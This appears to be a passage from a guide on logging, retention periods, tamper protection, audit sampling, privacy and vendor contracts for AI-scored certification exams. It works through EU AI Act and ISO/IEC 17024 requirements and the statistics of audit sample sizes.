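The table compares these periods with the other rules. The 17024 row comes from the 2025 draft, although standard.md's *CENELEC 04.2026* (2026) now lists the final edition as a European standard.

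| Rule | Who must keep the records | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider | Technical and quality management documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | Six months, or longer if the purpose calls for it |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | Six months, or longer if the purpose calls for it |
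| ISO/IEC 17024 draft, clause 7.1 | Certification body | Records of applicants, candidates and certified people, including exam records | One full certification cycle, or as other obligations require |
| NCCA guidance | Certification programme | Candidate, exam and certification records | No number; NCCA's standards and the law apply |

The 10-year rule in the *EU AI Act* covers documents about the system, not the log of Dana's score. A certifier that deletes logs after six months could break the ISO/IEC rule. If Dana's certificate would have lasted five years, the certifier should keep her exam records for at least that long. The draft does not explain how the cycle applies to someone who failed and never started one, so the cautious reading is to use the certificate's normal length.

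The draft separately requires keeping enough information to trace a decision in an appeal. For an AI-scored essay, that should include the log entries behind the score. A certifier can copy these entries into the candidate's exam record and let the vendor delete its technical logs sooner.

### Retention, access and tamper protection by stakes

Legal minimums do not depend on the stakes rating, but a body can add to them. These periods and protections are suggestions.

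| Stakes | Retention | Access | Tamper protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a practice test | Until the complaint period ends, or six months if the use is legally high-risk and that is longer | Staff who run the test | Regular backups |
| Medium, such as a software micro-credential | One certification cycle | Named staff, with examiners limited to their own cases | Staff can add corrections but cannot overwrite entries |
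| High, such as a nursing licence | One certification cycle plus the time limits for appeals and legal claims | As for medium, with a record of everyone who opens a file | As for medium, with linked hashes and a copy of the latest hash held outside the body |

Linked hashes make secret changes to a log easier to detect. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But a person who controls the entire log could recalculate the chain. The credentialing body can make this detectable by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor each day, because a rewritten log would no longer match the hash the auditor holds.

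Basic logging can be quick to set up. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up an open-source logging tool in about 32 person-hours over two working days. Its logs recorded which client organisation used the AI, but not who oversaw it. With similar logs in credentialing, an appeals reviewer would not know which examiner to ask.

### Unfinished logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, could eventually give vendors a common log format. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the standard's scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events.

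The standard is close to completion. National bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). It reached the final draft stage by June and was still listed there on 12 September 2026, according to an ISO project record cited in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026).

Even after publication, the international standard alone will not create a presumption that a system complies with the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that European standards build on the international work and add the legal mapping. The European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026 and had not been approved by late September. Its planned publication date is 30 May 2027, and it is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into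 service (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*). It is not specific to any sector, so certifiers will probably still need to define exam fields such as the marking guide and cut score version themselves.

### How many decisions to audit

An audit tests finished decisions to see whether the whole process works, including any human review before release. NCCA does not specify a sample size for the audits it requires.

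Suppose an auditor re-marks 300 randomly chosen results and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or just under 5%

The body can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of results.

| Results checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
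|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 600 | About 0.5% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

If the auditor finds one error in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%. A sample with no errors does not prove that every result is correct. If the true error rate were 0.1%, an auditor would find no errors in 300 results about 74% of the time, yet 50 of 50,000 candidates would have the wrong result.

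The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who notices only 80% of them can rule out only error rates above about 1.25% (1% ÷ 0.8). Auditors should re-mark responses without seeing the original score, because they are as open to anchoring as examiners are. They should also not check their own work. The ISO/IEC draft forbids this in internal audits, which it normally requires every 12 months.

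Staff should draw the sample from the list of results the body issued, because a sample drawn from the AI log would miss any decision the system failed to log. They should also check each version of the model separately. If the vendor updated the model halfway through and the 300 sampled results split evenly between the two versions, finding no errors shows only that each version's error rate is below about 2%.

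For a specialty that examines 20 people a year, sampling makes little sense. The auditor can check every result.

### Separate samples for fails and small groups

A single random sample can miss errors concentrated among a few candidates. In the micro-credential example, 300 of 2,000 candidates fail, so a random sample of 300 results would include only about 45 fails. If all 45 were correct, 17 of the 300 fails could still plausibly be wrong. The body should therefore take separate samples of fails and other adverse outcomes, such as cheating findings and refused renewals.

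Small groups need the same treatment. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 candidates dictated their answers because of a disability, and the AI got four of their results wrong, an error rate of 10%. The random sample would include only about six of these candidates, and roughly half the time it would miss all four errors. The group is small enough that the auditor should check all 40 results.

An auditor who samples passes and fails separately needs to weight the results by group size before calculating an overall error rate. Suppose 300 of 2,000 candidates fail and 1,700 pass. The auditor checks 200 fails and finds 10 errors (5%), then checks 200 passes and finds two (1%). Applying those rates to the full groups gives an estimated 15 + 17 = 32 errors among 2,000 candidates, or 1.6%. Adding the samples without weighting would give 12 errors in 400, or 3%, because fails make up half of the sample but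 only 15% of candidates.

The body should also audit the records. Someone who was not involved could pick 20 results, including some fails, and try to reconstruct each one from the records. This would reveal a missing guide version before an appeal depends on it.

### Privacy and exam security

A log detailed enough for an appeal may contain essays, voice recordings and videos of candidates' homes. Keeping everything for years increases the harm from a leak, but deleting too much can leave a candidate unable to challenge a result.

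Setting a separate retention period for each field reduces this conflict. Once the appeal period ends, the body could delete videos of candidates who had no flags but keep their scores and version numbers. It can store data on ethnicity or disability under a separate code, so that auditors can compare groups without seeing names. For reviewers, Yaacoub and colleagues suggest pseudonymous identifiers, such as "Examiner 17". A manager can hold the list of names and open it only for an investigation.

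Removing personal details can also destroy evidence. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that calculates hashes of inputs and outputs, then removes sensitive information before the log leaves the system. A hash can show whether a surviving copy of an essay is genuine, but it cannot recover deleted text. The credentialing body therefore needs to keep a complete copy, with tighter access than the ordinary log.

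A prompt log for generated exam questions needs protection because it may include the next exam and its answer key. NCCA limits access to designated people. It also requires programmes to audit how AI systems interact with confidential data and to have safeguards that keep such data out of AI training and external models. The log can store each question's number instead of its text, which can be kept in a secure question bank.

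Candidates who appeal may reasonably want to see the exam question, but the credentialing body may want to reuse it. The body could show candidates their essays, their marks on each criterion and the reasons for those marks, and let an independent reviewer see the question under a confidentiality agreement. Candidates then have to trust that reviewer, so if the dispute depends on the question's wording, the body should disclose the question and stop using it.

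### Vendors who withhold logs

Articles 19 and 26(6) apply only to logs under the organisation's control. If the vendor runs the scoring system on its own servers, the certifier may have few logs to keep. Article 21 lets authorities demand the vendor's logs with a reasoned request, but it does not give the certifier or the candidate that right.

Accreditors still hold the certifier responsible, and the ISO/IEC draft requires a legally enforceable agreement with each supplier of outsourced services. A certifier should use that agreement to secure:

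- the log fields for the relevant decision impact level, in a format that it can read without the vendor's software
- delivery within a few days of an appeal
- retention for as long as the certifier's own rules require, even if the contract ends
- notice of every change to the model, prompts or default settings

The vendor may rent a language model from another company. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist that covers whether the log records calls to such outside components, along with their outputs and versions. If the log omits the outside model's version, a vendor could truthfully report that its own software had not changed even though the scores had drifted. The checklist also covers whether the system raises an alert when someone tries to tamper with the logs.

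Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason for a vendor to withhold a model's internal settings from the logs, but not the score the model gave Dana or the guide it used. A certifier that cannot get these fields can still record what it sends to the vendor and what comes back. This would be enough for practice feedback. For a licence exam, it would leave too many appeals without an explanation, and the certifier should choose another vendor or have people do the scoring.

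### A complete log of an empty review

Complete records can make a poor review look sound. An examiner could fill in every field by leaving each essay open for four minutes, accepting the AI's score and entering a plausible reason, without reading the essay.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the AI Act treats logging and oversight as separate duties. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) likewise argues that a record can formally satisfy the logging duty without supporting a finding that oversight was effective.

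One response is to log more of what people do. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes recording when authority passes between the AI and a person, whether the system's declared role matches its observed one, and who owns the final decision. These records would help a credentialing body compare an AI use's stated level with its actual one. The logs might show, for instance, that examiners stop opening essays when a deadline approaches.

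More detailed monitoring has limits. Examiners who know that the system counts minutes can leave an essay open while they do something else, and tracking every scroll and click intrudes on their privacy. The credentialing body learns more by testing the review itself with planted errors and blind re-marking, and it should keep the results in the evidence file. If Examiner 17's log shows no problems but she misses 15 of 20 planted errors, the body should recheck the scores she approved.
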